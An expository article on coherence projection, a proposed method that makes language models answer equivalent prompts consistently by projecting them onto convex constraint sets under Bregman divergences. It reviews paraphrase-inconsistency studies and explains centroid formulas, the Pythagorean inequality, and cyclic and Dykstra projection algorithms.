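# Improving language models by projecting them onto consistency constraints

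## What it means to improve a model by making it consistent

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. It often gives different answers to the same question when the wording changes. Coherence projection is a proposed method for improving a model by removing these inconsistencies. The user specifies which prompts should get the same answer, without having to supply the correct one, and then replaces the model with the most similar model that answers those prompts the same way.

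Mohri, Schneider and Wu formally proposed this method in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025). They used a Bregman divergence to measure how far apart two models' distributions are, and proved that under certain assumptions the replacement is at least as close to an ideal model as the original. That paper is purely theoretical, but the same researchers followed it with training algorithms and experiments on small models in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026).

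### Prompts, outputs and answers

A language model may give different replies to the same question, because most systems draw each reply at random, with some replies more likely than others. Researchers therefore describe a model as a rule that assigns each prompt x a probability distribution π(x) over possible outputs. The probability of an output y is π(y | x). The model is like an enormous table with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible output, where the entries in each row add up to one. Training changes these entries. The model before any improvement is the baseline model, π₀.

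An output is usually much longer than the answer it contains. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the output shows that a woman has nine eggs left at $2 each and ends with the answer, $18. A short program can pick out the 18. Mohri and colleagues (2026) call the long text the reasoning trace and the rule that picks out the answer the extraction function. Many traces end in the same answer, so the probability of the answer 18 is the total probability of all the traces that end in it. Nobody can list all those traces, which makes it harder to train a model on its answers than on its texts. But the answers are usually what should agree, since two sound solutions to a problem may have hardly a sentence in common.

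### How often rewording changes the answer

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-4, an open-weight language model, for the total thickness of four books on a shelf. The first is 31 mm thick, the second 50 mm, the third 5 mm less than the second, and the fourth twice as thick as the first. Phi-4 correctly answered 188 mm, and did so again when the problem came in very polite wording and when the shelf was in an artist's studio. But when a rewording split the problem into a series of smaller questions, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information. A second language model had checked that each rewording kept the answer the same. That check may have been wrong here, because the shortened version printed in the paper has questions where the original had facts. Such doubts matter for any method that enforces consistency, because requiring equal answers only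 makes sense if the prompts are equivalent.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model write paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks, then discarded any that stayed too close to the original wording or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases that both versions had the same meaning. The researchers also switched off random sampling, so that a changed reply could come only from the changed wording. They then counted the questions on which a model's replies received different grades, such as correct on one wording and incorrect on another.

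For GPT-4.1, the share was 30% on SimpleQA (short factual questions), 21% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 15% on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and 8% on MATH-500 (harder mathematics). The smallest of the thirteen models had the highest share, just under 48%. On the factual benchmarks, two different wrong answers receive the same grade, so the count misses some conflicts.

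Average accuracy hides most of the changes in individual results. When Faghih and colleagues took GPT-4.1's majority result across all wordings of each SimpleQA question, that result differed from the one on the original wording for 14% of the questions. But the gains and losses happened to cancel, so accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones do better, at least on simple rewording. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions in five versions each. GPT-5.4 got 98.9% of the plain versions right but answered all five versions correctly for only 86.6% of the questions. Chance explains part of that drop, since five independent tries at 98.9% would all succeed about 95% of the time. The rest comes from the rewordings. Changing a question to the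 passive voice did almost no harm, but GPT-5.4 got every version right for only half of a group of questions built around stacked negations.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that stating the same probabilities once as gains and once as losses changed the category of GPT-5's recommendation in 33% of cases and of Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 23%. But in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of clinical dilemmas, paraphrases flipped the decisions of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro no more often than repeating the same wording did. The rate of inconsistency therefore depends on the task and the kind of rewording, and ordinary paraphrases may now be among the rewordings that affect the strongest models least.

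### Improvement without new facts

Developers normally improve a model with labels, which are correct answers or ratings from outside the model. Self-improvement without labels instead builds the training signal from the model's own outputs. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask why this should make the model any better, since the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that reworking a model's own outputs cannot create information the model lacked.

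The usual reply is that models contain knowledge that is hard to get at. Huang and colleagues locate it in the gap between producing a good answer and recognising one, which is often easier. Rewording a question can also reveal such knowledge. Faghih and colleagues found that models which failed a question in its original form often answered some paraphrase of it correctly, in some cases for an additional 30% of the questions. A few of those successes must be luck, because more wordings mean more tries. Still, a model that knows the answer under one wording and misses it under another can improve without learning any new facts about the world.

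Coherence projection does use some outside information, because a person or another program has to confirm that two prompts ask the same thing. This information is about the questions, and it is usually much easier to get than the answers.

A method can also extract hidden knowledge only if the model has it. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a label-free method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of logic puzzles only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved by 31% relative to its starting score. The researchers estimate that their method needs a base accuracy of about 30% on this task before its signal outweighs its noise. Their method was not projection, but projection probably has the same limit. Repeated training also risks narrowing the range of answers. As Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out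 in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, the same model produces both the candidate answers and the signal that selects among them, so each round of training changes what the next round has to work with.

### Coherent and correct

If a model gives two conflicting answers to one question, at least one of them is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) introduced a testing method based on this observation. Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. No team can win without surviving the group stage, so we can tell before the tournament starts that at least one of these probabilities is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which one.

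Testing a model for consistency doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it works even where the model is better than any human. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player, changed its estimate of the winning chances by up to 69% when Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored certain positions in ways that cannot affect the game.

A model is coherent if it satisfies the stated consistency requirement exactly, but a coherent model can still be wrong. For example, a model that replied "188 mm" to every prompt would satisfy any requirement that answers be equal. Real models also give wrong answers consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that appears in the model's most likely reply and in every one of a batch of random samples (fifteen in that study). A consistency check finds no conflict among these replies,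 so it misses the error.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten leading models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. Models whose two steps agreed more often were also more prone to a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for general medical knowledge. This is evidence against Mohri and colleagues' view that internal consistency is a good proxy for a model's quality, at least when it is used to choose between models. It is much weaker evidence about projection, which compares a model with a repaired version of itself, because within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on it. The researchers also measured agreement between producing and judging rather than between paraphrases.

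### The smallest change that removes the conflict

Consistency alone does not determine how a developer should change an inconsistent model. For example, a baseline model might give "yes" a probability of 80% under one wording of a yes-or-no question and 40% under another. A model that gave 80% under both wordings would be coherent, as would one that gave 40% or 0% under both. Most models in the coherent set, which contains every model that satisfies the requirement, are useless.

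Projection picks the member of that set closest to the baseline, in order to keep what the baseline has already learned. In the example, the new probability falls between 40% and 80%, and its exact value depends on the measure of closeness and how often each wording appears. If the right answer is "yes", the new model does better on the second wording and worse on the first, so the most we can hope for is an overall gain across prompts. If the baseline had favored the wrong answer under both wordings, for instance by giving "yes" probabilities of 20% and 10%, the projected model would favor it too.

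Mohri and colleagues apply this operation to the trained model to find new parameters, so that every later reply comes from a model that treats equivalent prompts alike. The training takes compute, but a developer only has to do it once.

Projection can also act during decoding, when the system turns probabilities into a reply, without changing the model's parameters. For every question, software has to give the model several wordings and combine the results into a single answer. Faghih and colleagues tried a loosely related method, in which the model first writes its own paraphrases of a question and then answers with all of them in its context. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but all six also gave more wrong ones because they declined to answer less often. Few users would consider GPT-3.5-turbo improved, since its correct answers rose from 9.2% to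 12.3% while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

One can also correct a set of answers that a model has already given, without changing the model. If it gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, the smallest correction lowers the first number and raises the second until they are equal. This requires only the numbers and the rule that connects them, so it works on models whose parameters are secret.

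### Majority votes and self-judging

The best-known method with a similar aim is self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. It samples many outputs for one prompt (40 in their main tests), extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. The idea is that sound reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while faulty reasoning leads to many different ones. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% without any training. But the vote only settles disagreements among samples from a single prompt, so the model can still give a different answer when the question is paraphrased. Mohri and colleagues describe their method as the conceptual inverse of self-consistency. Self-consistency uses the model's disagreements with itself each time it answers a question, while projection is meant to remove them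 from the parameters permanently.

Another common approach is to have the model score its own outputs and then train it towards the ones with high scores. Mohri and colleagues object that the scores carry the model's own biases and can reinforce its blind spots, whereas coherence compares outputs with one another without rating their quality. Mancoridis and Hitzig give reason to distrust such scores, describing models that rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then fail to pick it. But the two approaches differ less than the objection suggests, because projection also relies on the model's own probabilities. A mistake that the model makes under every wording will survive projection as easily as it survives a vote or a self-assigned score.

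## Bregman divergences and how a projection is computed

To find the coherent model closest to the baseline, we need a measure of how far apart two models are. Mohri and colleagues allow any Bregman divergence. This family of measures includes squared distance and KL divergence, and is named after Lev Bregman, who introduced it in *A relaxation method of finding a common point of convex sets* (1967). A version of Pythagoras' theorem holds for every Bregman divergence, and the proof that projection improves a model uses this theorem.

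For example, suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 when asked a question and 0.1 when asked a paraphrase of it, and users send the two wordings equally often. With the probability of "yes" first, the two distributions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), and projection has to replace both with a single distribution.

### From a convex function to a divergence

Each Bregman divergence comes from a convex function F, its generator. The graph of a convex function curves upwards, so the tangent at any point q never rises above the graph. The divergence of p from q is the height of the graph above that tangent at p:

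B_F(p‖q) = F(p) − F(q) − ⟨∇F(q), p − q⟩

Here ∇F(q), the gradient, lists the slopes of F at q, one for each coordinate. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The divergence is never negative. If F is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches, the divergence is zero only when p = q.

Take the sum of squares, F(p) = ‖p‖², as the generator. Its gradient at q is 2q, and the divergence is squared distance:

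‖p‖² − ‖q‖² − 2⟨q, p − q⟩ = ‖p‖² − 2⟨p, q⟩ + ‖q‖² = ‖p − q‖²

KL divergence comes from the negative entropy, F(p) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The slope in coordinate i is log qᵢ + 1, and substituting it into the definition gives

B_F(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − Σ pᵢ + Σ qᵢ

If p and q are probability distributions, both add up to 1, so the last two sums cancel and the formula becomes KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If outcomes follow p, a forecaster who predicts q has an average log loss of −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, while one who predicts p has −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. KL(p‖q) is the difference, the extra average log loss from predicting q instead of p. The longer formula also works for lists of positive numbers that don't add up to 1, which is useful when computing a projection.

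A model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so Mohri and colleagues measure the divergence between two models by averaging the divergences on the individual prompts, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. They prove that this average is also a Bregman divergence, generated by the average of F over prompts. Any general fact about Bregman divergences between lists of numbers therefore also holds between models.

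### Two arguments with different roles

A Bregman divergence is usually not symmetric. In the example, the KL divergence of (0.8, 0.2) from (0.1, 0.9) is 1.36, but the divergence in the other direction is 1.15. The triangle inequality can also fail, even for squared distance. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

A Bregman divergence B_F(p‖q) is easier to minimise over p than over q. With q fixed, it equals F(p) minus a linear function of p, so it is convex in p, and any local minimum over a convex set is also a global minimum. There is no such guarantee when minimising over q, because the divergence may not be convex in q. With F(x) = −log x, for example, it is concave in q once q is more than twice p.

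The projection of q onto a set C is the member p of C that minimises B_F(p‖q), so the unknown is the first argument. There is exactly one such member if C is convex and closed (it includes its boundary) and the generator is Legendre. A Legendre generator is strictly convex and smooth inside its domain, and it gets steeper without limit towards any edge of that domain. Negative entropy does this because its slope contains a log p term, which falls to minus infinity as p approaches 0.

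Because of this steepness, the KL projection gives every answer a positive probability whenever the starting distribution and some member of C both do. A squared-distance projection can set some probabilities to zero. This is one reason Imre Csiszár, in *Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background*, prefers KL divergence to squared distance for lists of non-negative numbers.

### The Pythagorean inequality

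Let C be a closed convex set, q a point outside it, and q̄ the projection of q onto C. Then every member p of C satisfies

B_F(p‖q) ≥ B_F(p‖q̄) + B_F(q̄‖q)

Moving from q to q̄ therefore brings us closer to every member of C by at least the size of the move. This is why projection can help without labels. If the ideal model is in C, projecting q brings us closer to it, even though we don't know which member it is.

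The proof starts from the fact that q̄ is the closest member of C to q. Because C is convex, it contains the whole line segment from q̄ to p. If we leave q̄ and walk along this segment, the divergence from q cannot start by falling, since that would lead to a member of C closer than q̄. The gradient of B_F(p‖q) in its first argument is ∇F(p) − ∇F(q), so the slope at the start of the walk is

⟨∇F(q̄) − ∇F(q), p − q̄⟩ ≥ 0

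This is the first-order optimality condition. Next, write out the three divergences in the Pythagorean inequality using the definition. The terms F(p), F(q) and F(q̄) all cancel, and what is left is an identity that holds for any three points:

B_F(p‖q) − B_F(p‖q̄) − B_F(q̄‖q) = ⟨∇F(q̄) − ∇F(q), p − q̄⟩

The right-hand side is the slope, which cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. For squared distance, the slope condition means that the triangle with corners p, q̄ and q has an angle of at least 90 degrees at q̄. When the angle is exactly 90 degrees, we get the Pythagorean theorem.

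The inequality becomes an equality if we can also move from q̄ directly away from p without leaving C. The divergence cannot initially decrease in that direction either, so the slope must be zero. We can always move this way in an affine set, because it contains the entire line through any two of its members.

Csiszár developed this geometry for KL divergence, which takes the place of squared distance, in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (1975). He showed that a distribution in a convex set is the projection exactly when it satisfies the Pythagorean inequality for every member of the set. He also proved that equality holds when the projection is an inner point, meaning that every segment from another member to the projection can be extended slightly past it without leaving the set. However, he constructed a set, using infinitely many linear constraints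 on distributions over an interval, for which the equality fails. This problem does not arise with a finite number of outcomes, which is the case that Mohri and colleagues study. They prove the equality on affine sets for every Legendre generator.

### The centroid formula

The coherence requirement treats each orbit separately, where an orbit is a group of prompts that the invariance mapping turns into one another. A coherent model gives every prompt in the orbit the same distribution c. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the baseline's distributions for these prompts, and let λₖ be the share of the orbit's traffic that goes to prompt k. The closest choice of c minimises

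Σ λₖ B_F(c‖qₖ)

The gradient of this sum in c is Σ λₖ(∇F(c) − ∇F(qₖ)). The shares add up to 1, so setting the gradient to zero gives the centroid formula:

∇F(c) = Σ λₖ ∇F(qₖ)

To compute c, we take the generator's gradient at each distribution, form the weighted average of these gradients, and find the point whose gradient equals that average. The last step is possible because a Legendre generator never has the same gradient at two points. For squared distance, the gradient is proportional to the distribution, so c is the weighted arithmetic mean. For KL divergence, the gradient contains logarithms, so c is the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities. The generator −Σ log pᵢ, which produces the Itakura–Saito divergence, has a gradient with entries −1/pᵢ, so c is the weighted harmonic mean.

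The result changes if we put the unknown distribution in the second position and minimise Σ λₖ B_F(qₖ‖c). The answer is then the arithmetic mean for every Bregman divergence, KL included. An identity that appears in *Learning to Rank With Bregman Divergences and Monotone Retargeting* (2012) explains why. If μ is the arithmetic mean of the qₖ, then for any c

Σ λₖ B_F(qₖ‖c) = Σ λₖ B_F(qₖ‖μ) + B_F(μ‖c)

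Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c = μ, so the mean is the best choice. *The Burbea-Rao and Bhattacharyya centroids* (2010) describes this as surprising, since the function we are minimising may not be convex. According to *Strong Coresets for Hard and Soft Bregman Clustering* (2015), Banerjee and colleagues proved in 2005 that the arithmetic mean is always the best choice only for Bregman divergences.

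Minimising KL(π‖π₀) averages the logarithms of the baseline's probabilities, while minimising KL(π₀‖π) averages the probabilities. The difference is largest when the model nearly rules out an answer under one wording. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 under one wording and 0.0001 under another. Averaging the probabilities gives about 0.25, but averaging the logarithms and rescaling gives about 0.01. With logarithms, if the model is very sure that an answer is wrong under a single wording, that can be enough to bring the answer's combined probability close to zero. If the probability under one wording is exactly zero, the combined probability is zero too.

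The improvement theorems use the order KL(π‖π₀), with the unknown model first. Training methods don't always use the average that matches this order. For example, *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026), which builds on the follow-up work by Mohri and colleagues, gives the arithmetic mean and the mode (the most common answer) as ways to form the consensus target, the distribution over answers that a model is trained towards.

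### Projecting in two steps

The centroid doesn't have to be a probability distribution. Geometric means of probabilities add up to less than 1 unless all the distributions are the same. The model class Π may impose further limits, since it contains only the models that the developer allows as a result. Mohri and colleagues therefore split the projection into two steps:

1. Replace the baseline's distributions within each orbit by their centroid, without requiring the total to be 1. This produces a coherent table of numbers, π̄.
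2. Project π̄ onto the coherent models in Π.

The direct method instead projects π₀ onto the coherent models in Π all at once. It isn't obvious that the two methods should agree, because stopping at an intermediate set on the way can change where a projection ends up. They agree here because of the Pythagorean equality. Consider all coherent tables, including those with negative entries. They form a linear subspace, which is a kind of affine set, so every coherent model π satisfies

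B_F(π‖π₀) = B_F(π‖π̄) + B_F(π̄‖π₀)

The last term is the same for every π, so the coherent model in Π that is closest to π₀ is also the closest to π̄. The second step finds this model. Csiszár used this argument in 1975 to prove what he called the transitivity of KL projections.

The argument does not yet cover the method's first step, which projects onto the set of coherent tables with no negative entries. This set is not affine, because a line through two such tables eventually reaches negative entries. The argument still works if projecting onto the larger subspace, which allows negative entries, never produces one, because then the two projections are the same. Mohri and colleagues show that this is true for two large classes of generators.

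Quadratic generators give squared distance and versions of it that weight or combine the coordinates. Their centroid is the arithmetic mean, and an average of non-negative numbers can't be negative. Separable generators, such as negative entropy, have the form F(p) = Σ f(pᵢ), where f is a one-dimensional function. The centroid formula then applies to each coordinate separately, so the slope f′(cᵢ) is an average of the slopes at the baseline's probabilities. Because the slope of a convex function increases, cᵢ must lie between the smallest and largest of those probabilities. If f is infinitely steep at zero and one of the probabilities is zero, any positive cᵢ would make the divergence infinite, so cᵢ is zero as well.

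The equivalence holds for any other Legendre generator whose centroids also stay non-negative. But without strict convexity, two points can have the same gradient, so the centroid formula may not give a unique answer.

The difficulty of the second step depends on Π. If Π contains every possible model, we only have to make each distribution add up to 1. Under squared distance, the arithmetic mean already adds up to 1. Under KL divergence, we divide by the total, because the optimality condition for a fixed total requires ∇F(p) − ∇F(c) to be the same in every coordinate. For negative entropy, this difference is log(pᵢ/cᵢ), so every entry has to grow by the same factor. If Π contains only the models that a particular neural network can represent, there is generally no formula for the second step, so developers have to approximate it by training.

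### The yes-or-no example

In the example, both wordings have a weight of one half. Under squared distance, the new probability of "yes" for both wordings is the average of 0.8 and 0.1, which is 0.45.

Under KL divergence, the first step is to take the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each answer. This gives √(0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.283 for "yes" and √(0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.424 for "no". Dividing both by their sum, about 0.707, gives the distribution (0.4, 0.6), so the new probability of "yes" is 0.4.

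We can check this against the direct projection, which is easier to follow in terms of odds. The baseline's odds in favor of "yes" are 4 to 1 under one wording and 1 to 9 under the other. With only two answers, projecting directly under KL divergence means taking the geometric mean of the odds. The geometric mean of 4 and 1/9 is 2/3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.4. This is lower than 0.45 because the model was more confident when it favored "no", and averaging logarithms gives extra influence to probabilities near 0 or 1. Both projected models favor "no" under both wordings.

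The example also confirms the Pythagorean equality, which holds for any coherent model. For instance, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 under both wordings has an average KL divergence of 0.367 from the baseline. This equals the sum of its divergence from the projected model (0.020) and the projected model's divergence from the baseline (0.347).

If users sent the paraphrase three times as often as the original question, squared distance would give 0.275 and KL divergence about 0.21. A developer who estimates these frequencies badly will get a different projected model.

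### Several requirements at once

A developer may want a model to satisfy several requirements at once. If each requirement is that certain prompts get equal answers, it is enough to merge any overlapping groups of prompts and average within the resulting groups. For other requirements, projecting onto each one may be simple even though there is no simple formula for projecting onto all of them together. In that case, cyclic Bregman projection projects onto the first requirement, then projects the result onto the second, and so on, returning to the first after the last.

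A special case of this procedure is older than Bregman's paper. Statisticians often need to adjust a table of numbers so that its rows and columns have known totals. They rescale each row to its correct total, which usually makes the column totals wrong. Then they rescale the columns, which makes the row totals slightly wrong, and repeat. Csiszár traces the method to Kruithof in 1937 and to Deming and Stephan in 1940. In 1968, Ireland and Kullback pointed out that each rescaling is a KL projection.

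Csiszár's 1975 paper proved that cyclic KL projections onto any linear sets of distributions converge to the projection of the starting point onto their intersection, provided that there are finitely many outcomes and the intersection contains a distribution at a finite divergence from the start. The proof uses the Pythagorean equality at every step. Let p be a distribution in the intersection at a finite divergence from the start, and let pₙ be the result after n steps. Then

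KL(p‖pₙ₋₁) = KL(p‖pₙ) + KL(pₙ‖pₙ₋₁)

Each step therefore brings the result closer to p by exactly the size of the step. The starting divergence is finite, so the steps must shrink towards zero, and the results converge to a distribution p* that belongs to all the sets. Adding the equations for all the steps shows that KL(p‖q), where q is the starting point, equals KL(p‖p*) plus a constant that doesn't depend on p. KL(p‖q) is therefore smallest when p = p*, so p* is the projection.

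This proof fails for sets that are convex but not affine, such as those defined by inequalities. Under some technical conditions, cyclic projection still finds a point that satisfies every requirement, but not necessarily the closest one. For example, suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates an 80% chance of winning an election. Their chances can't add up to more than 100%. The second candidate can run only if a court allows it, which has a 40% chance, so that candidate's chance of winning can't exceed 40%. Under squared distance, projecting onto the first requirement and then the second gives 50% and 40%, which meets both, but the closest pair that meets both is 60% and 40%.

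Cyclic projection does not find the closest pair of forecasts that meets both requirements. Capping the second forecast at 40% gives 80% and 40%. These add up to 120%, so the next projection lowers each by 10 points, to 70% and 30%. Both requirements now hold, so the procedure stops, but it has lowered the second forecast further than necessary.

The statistician Richard Dykstra found a correction for this problem, first for squared distance in 1983 and then for KL divergence in 1985. His algorithm records what each projection removed and adds it back before projecting onto the same set again. In the example, the cap removed 40 points from the second forecast. The next round starts from 70% and 30%, so the algorithm adds the 40 points back to the second forecast to get 70% and 70%, then applies the cap again to get 70% and 40%. Next, it restores the 10 points that the other projection took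 from each forecast, which gives 80% and 50%. These sum to 130%, so it subtracts 15 points from each to get 65% and 35%. The following round ends at 62.5% and 37.5%, and each round after that halves the remaining distance to the correct answer of 60% and 40%.

For other Bregman divergences, the algorithm adds the correction to the gradient ∇F instead of to the point. With KL divergence, the gradient contains the logarithm of each entry, so adding the correction multiplies that entry by a factor. Benamou, Carlier and colleagues (2014) write out this version in *Iterative Bregman Projections for Regularized Transportation Problems* and use it when a problem includes inequalities, while plain cyclic projections are enough for their equality constraints. Bregman, Censor and Reich (1999) and Bauschke and Lewis (2000) proved, under somewhat different technical conditions, that the corrected algorithm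 converges to the projection for general convex sets.

Dykstra's algorithm needs only the projection onto each separate set, so it is useful when the intersection is complicated, but it can converge slowly. *On Dykstra's algorithm* (Bauschke, Burachik et al., 2020) gives conditions under which it reaches the exact projection in finitely many steps. The paper also shows that the algorithm can stall for an arbitrarily long time, so a result that has stopped changing may still be some distance from the projection.

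## Which consistency requirements form convex sets

The Pythagorean inequality guarantees that projection brings a model closer to the ideal, but only if the projection is onto a convex set. A developer therefore has to write the consistency requirement as a set of models and check that this set is convex.

A model gives a probability for each possible output to each prompt, so we can treat it as a point whose coordinates are those probabilities. The models that satisfy a requirement form a convex set if every mixture of two of them also satisfies it. To mix two models in proportions of 30 to 70, a program draws each reply from the first model with 30% probability and otherwise from the second.

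### Invariance mappings and orbits

An invariance mapping Φ turns each prompt x into another prompt Φ(x) that should get the same answer. Mohri and colleagues call Φ an invariance mapping if π*(x) = π*(Φ(x)) for every prompt x, where π* is the reference model, the ideal model against which they measure improvement. Their examples are rewriting a sentence in the passive voice and, for a vision model, rotating an image by 90 degrees.

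Applying Φ repeatedly to a prompt produces its orbit. If Φ rotates an image by a quarter turn, four applications return the original, so the orbit has four members. Whether this rotation is a valid invariance mapping depends on the task. It is valid for recognising cats, because an upside-down cat is still a cat. It is invalid for reading handwritten digits, because the orbit of a 6 contains a 9.

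For simplicity, most of the proofs assume that Φ is an involution: applying it twice gives back the original prompt, so orbits have at most two members. Paraphrasing is rarely an involution, since a paraphrase of a paraphrase is usually a third wording. Mohri and colleagues note that many of their results extend to longer orbits, and that a developer can instead sort prompts into groups that should get the same answer, without using a mapping.

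### Equal distributions

A model is coherent if π(x) = π(Φ(x)) for every prompt. This is shorthand for one equation per output:

π(y | x) − π(y | Φ(x)) = 0

The equation is linear, because it only adds and subtracts entries of the table. Suppose two models π and ρ both satisfy it, and we mix them with weights t and 1 − t. The mixture gives the output y these probabilities under the two prompts:

tπ(y | x) + (1 − t)ρ(y | x) and tπ(y | Φ(x)) + (1 − t)ρ(y | Φ(x))

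Because π and ρ are both coherent, the terms containing π are equal and so are the terms containing ρ. The mixture is therefore coherent too. Its entries are also non-negative and each row adds up to 1, so the coherent set is convex.

Other linear requirements, both equations and inequalities, also form convex sets. Mohri and colleagues mention negation as a possible invariance. Negating a yes-or-no question reverses the answer, so the probability of "yes" to the question should equal the probability of "no" to its negation, which is a linear equation. An example of a linear inequality is the requirement that adding a sentence of praise to a film review should not make a model less likely to classify it as positive.

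### Equal answers with different reasoning

The condition above applies to the whole text of the reply, including the reasoning. In their follow-up paper, Mohri and colleagues require only the final answers to match. If E is the extraction function, which picks the answer out of a text, the probability of an answer z is

ν(z | x) = Σ π(y | x), adding over all texts y with E(y) = z

Answer-level coherence means that ν(z | x) = ν(z | Φ(x)) for every answer z. Each side is a sum of entries of the table, so the condition is linear and the set of tables that satisfy it is convex.

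For example, suppose a model solves a word problem by algebra under one wording and by trial and error under another, and reaches the answer 18 with 80% probability both times. The model satisfies the answer-level condition but badly violates the full-text one. If no text had positive probability under both wordings, every model that satisfied the full-text condition would have infinite KL divergence from the baseline. A real model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so the projection exists, but it would favor texts that are unusual under both wordings.

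Answer-level projection avoids this problem. The KL divergence between two models on a prompt is the sum of two nonnegative parts. One compares how often the models reach each answer, and the other compares the texts that lead to each answer. The answer-level condition restricts only the answer probabilities, so the projection can leave the second part at zero. Suppose a question has two possible answers and two equally common wordings, and the probability of answering 18 is 80% under the first wording and 20% under the second. The projected probability is 50% for both. The projection multiplies the probability of every text that ends in 18 by 0.625 under the first wording and by 2.5 under the second, so the proportions among those texts stay the same.

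The answer-level condition is also more likely than a full-text one to hold for the ideal model. A good reply to a question in Spanish is in Spanish, so an ideal model would violate a requirement that the full text of its replies match for the question and its English translation. However, answer-level coherence does not correct bad reasoning that happens to reach the shared answer.

### Allowing some disagreement

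Exact equality may be too strict, so Mohri and colleagues also define a relaxed set. It contains every model for which

E[D(π(x), π(Φ(x)))] ≤ Λ

Here D measures the disagreement between two distributions, and Λ is the limit the developer sets. E is the average over prompts, weighted by how often each occurs. If D is zero only for identical distributions, setting Λ to zero gives back the coherent set. If the two "yes" probabilities in the earlier example (0.8 and 0.1) may differ by at most 0.1, the squared-distance projection changes them to 0.5 and 0.4 instead of 0.45 for both.

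Mixing two models changes both arguments of D at the same time. For the relaxed set to be convex, it therefore isn't enough for D to be convex in each argument separately. Mohri and colleagues require D to be jointly convex, which means that

D(tp + (1 − t)p′, tq + (1 − t)q′) ≤ tD(p, q) + (1 − t)D(p′, q′)

Suppose disagreement is measured by a jointly convex function. If two models each have an average disagreement of at most Λ, averaging the convexity inequality over prompts shows that their mixture does too. KL divergence, squared distance and total variation (for a yes-or-no question, the difference between the two "yes" probabilities) are all jointly convex.

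The chance that randomly drawn replies to two wordings of a question differ is not jointly convex in the two reply distributions. If the "yes" probabilities are p and q, this chance is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). It is linear in each probability when the other is fixed, so it is convex in each separately. The chance is zero for a model that always outputs "yes" and for one that always outputs "no", but it is one half for an equal mixture of the two, even though the mixture gives both wordings the same distribution. Reducing this chance makes a model more certain as well as more consistent. The follow-up paper uses a measure of this type for open-ended questions, where there is no reliable way to extract an answer.

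The limit applies to the average, so the inconsistency on a particular prompt can exceed it. With total variation and Λ = 0.1, a model can completely contradict itself on 10% of its traffic if it is perfectly consistent on the rest.

### Requirements that are not convex

Users mostly see a model's top answer, so a natural requirement is that the top answer be the same under both wordings. The set of models that meet this requirement is not convex. A model with "yes" probabilities of 1 under the first wording and 0.51 under the second meets it, because "yes" is the top answer both times. A model with probabilities of 0.4 and 0 also meets it, because "no" is the top answer both times. Averaging the two models gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.255, which make "yes" the top answer under the first wording and "no" the top answer under the second.

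Projecting onto this set can make a model worse. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for the model with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. The smallest change that removes the conflict, measured by squared distance, lowers 0.8 to 0.5, where "yes" and "no" tie. The ideal model, with probabilities of 1 and 1, satisfies the requirement, but the projection increases the squared distance to it from 0.85 to 1.06. Projecting onto the coherent set instead gives 0.45 and 0.45, which lowers the squared distance to 0.605.

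Tests that switch off random sampling, such as the one by Faghih and colleagues, measure agreement between single replies rather than between answer distributions. Models with equal answer distributions also have the same top answer, apart from ties. A developer who wants top answers to agree can therefore require equal distributions. That requirement is convex, but it is also stronger, so the developer has to change the model more.

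Requiring two answers to differ does not define a convex set either. The pairs of "yes" probabilities (1, 0) and (0, 1) both meet the requirement, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), does not. Such requirements are common in metamorphic testing, a way of testing software when nobody knows the correct output. As *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) explains, the tester states how the outputs for related inputs should stay the same or predictably change, then looks for violations.

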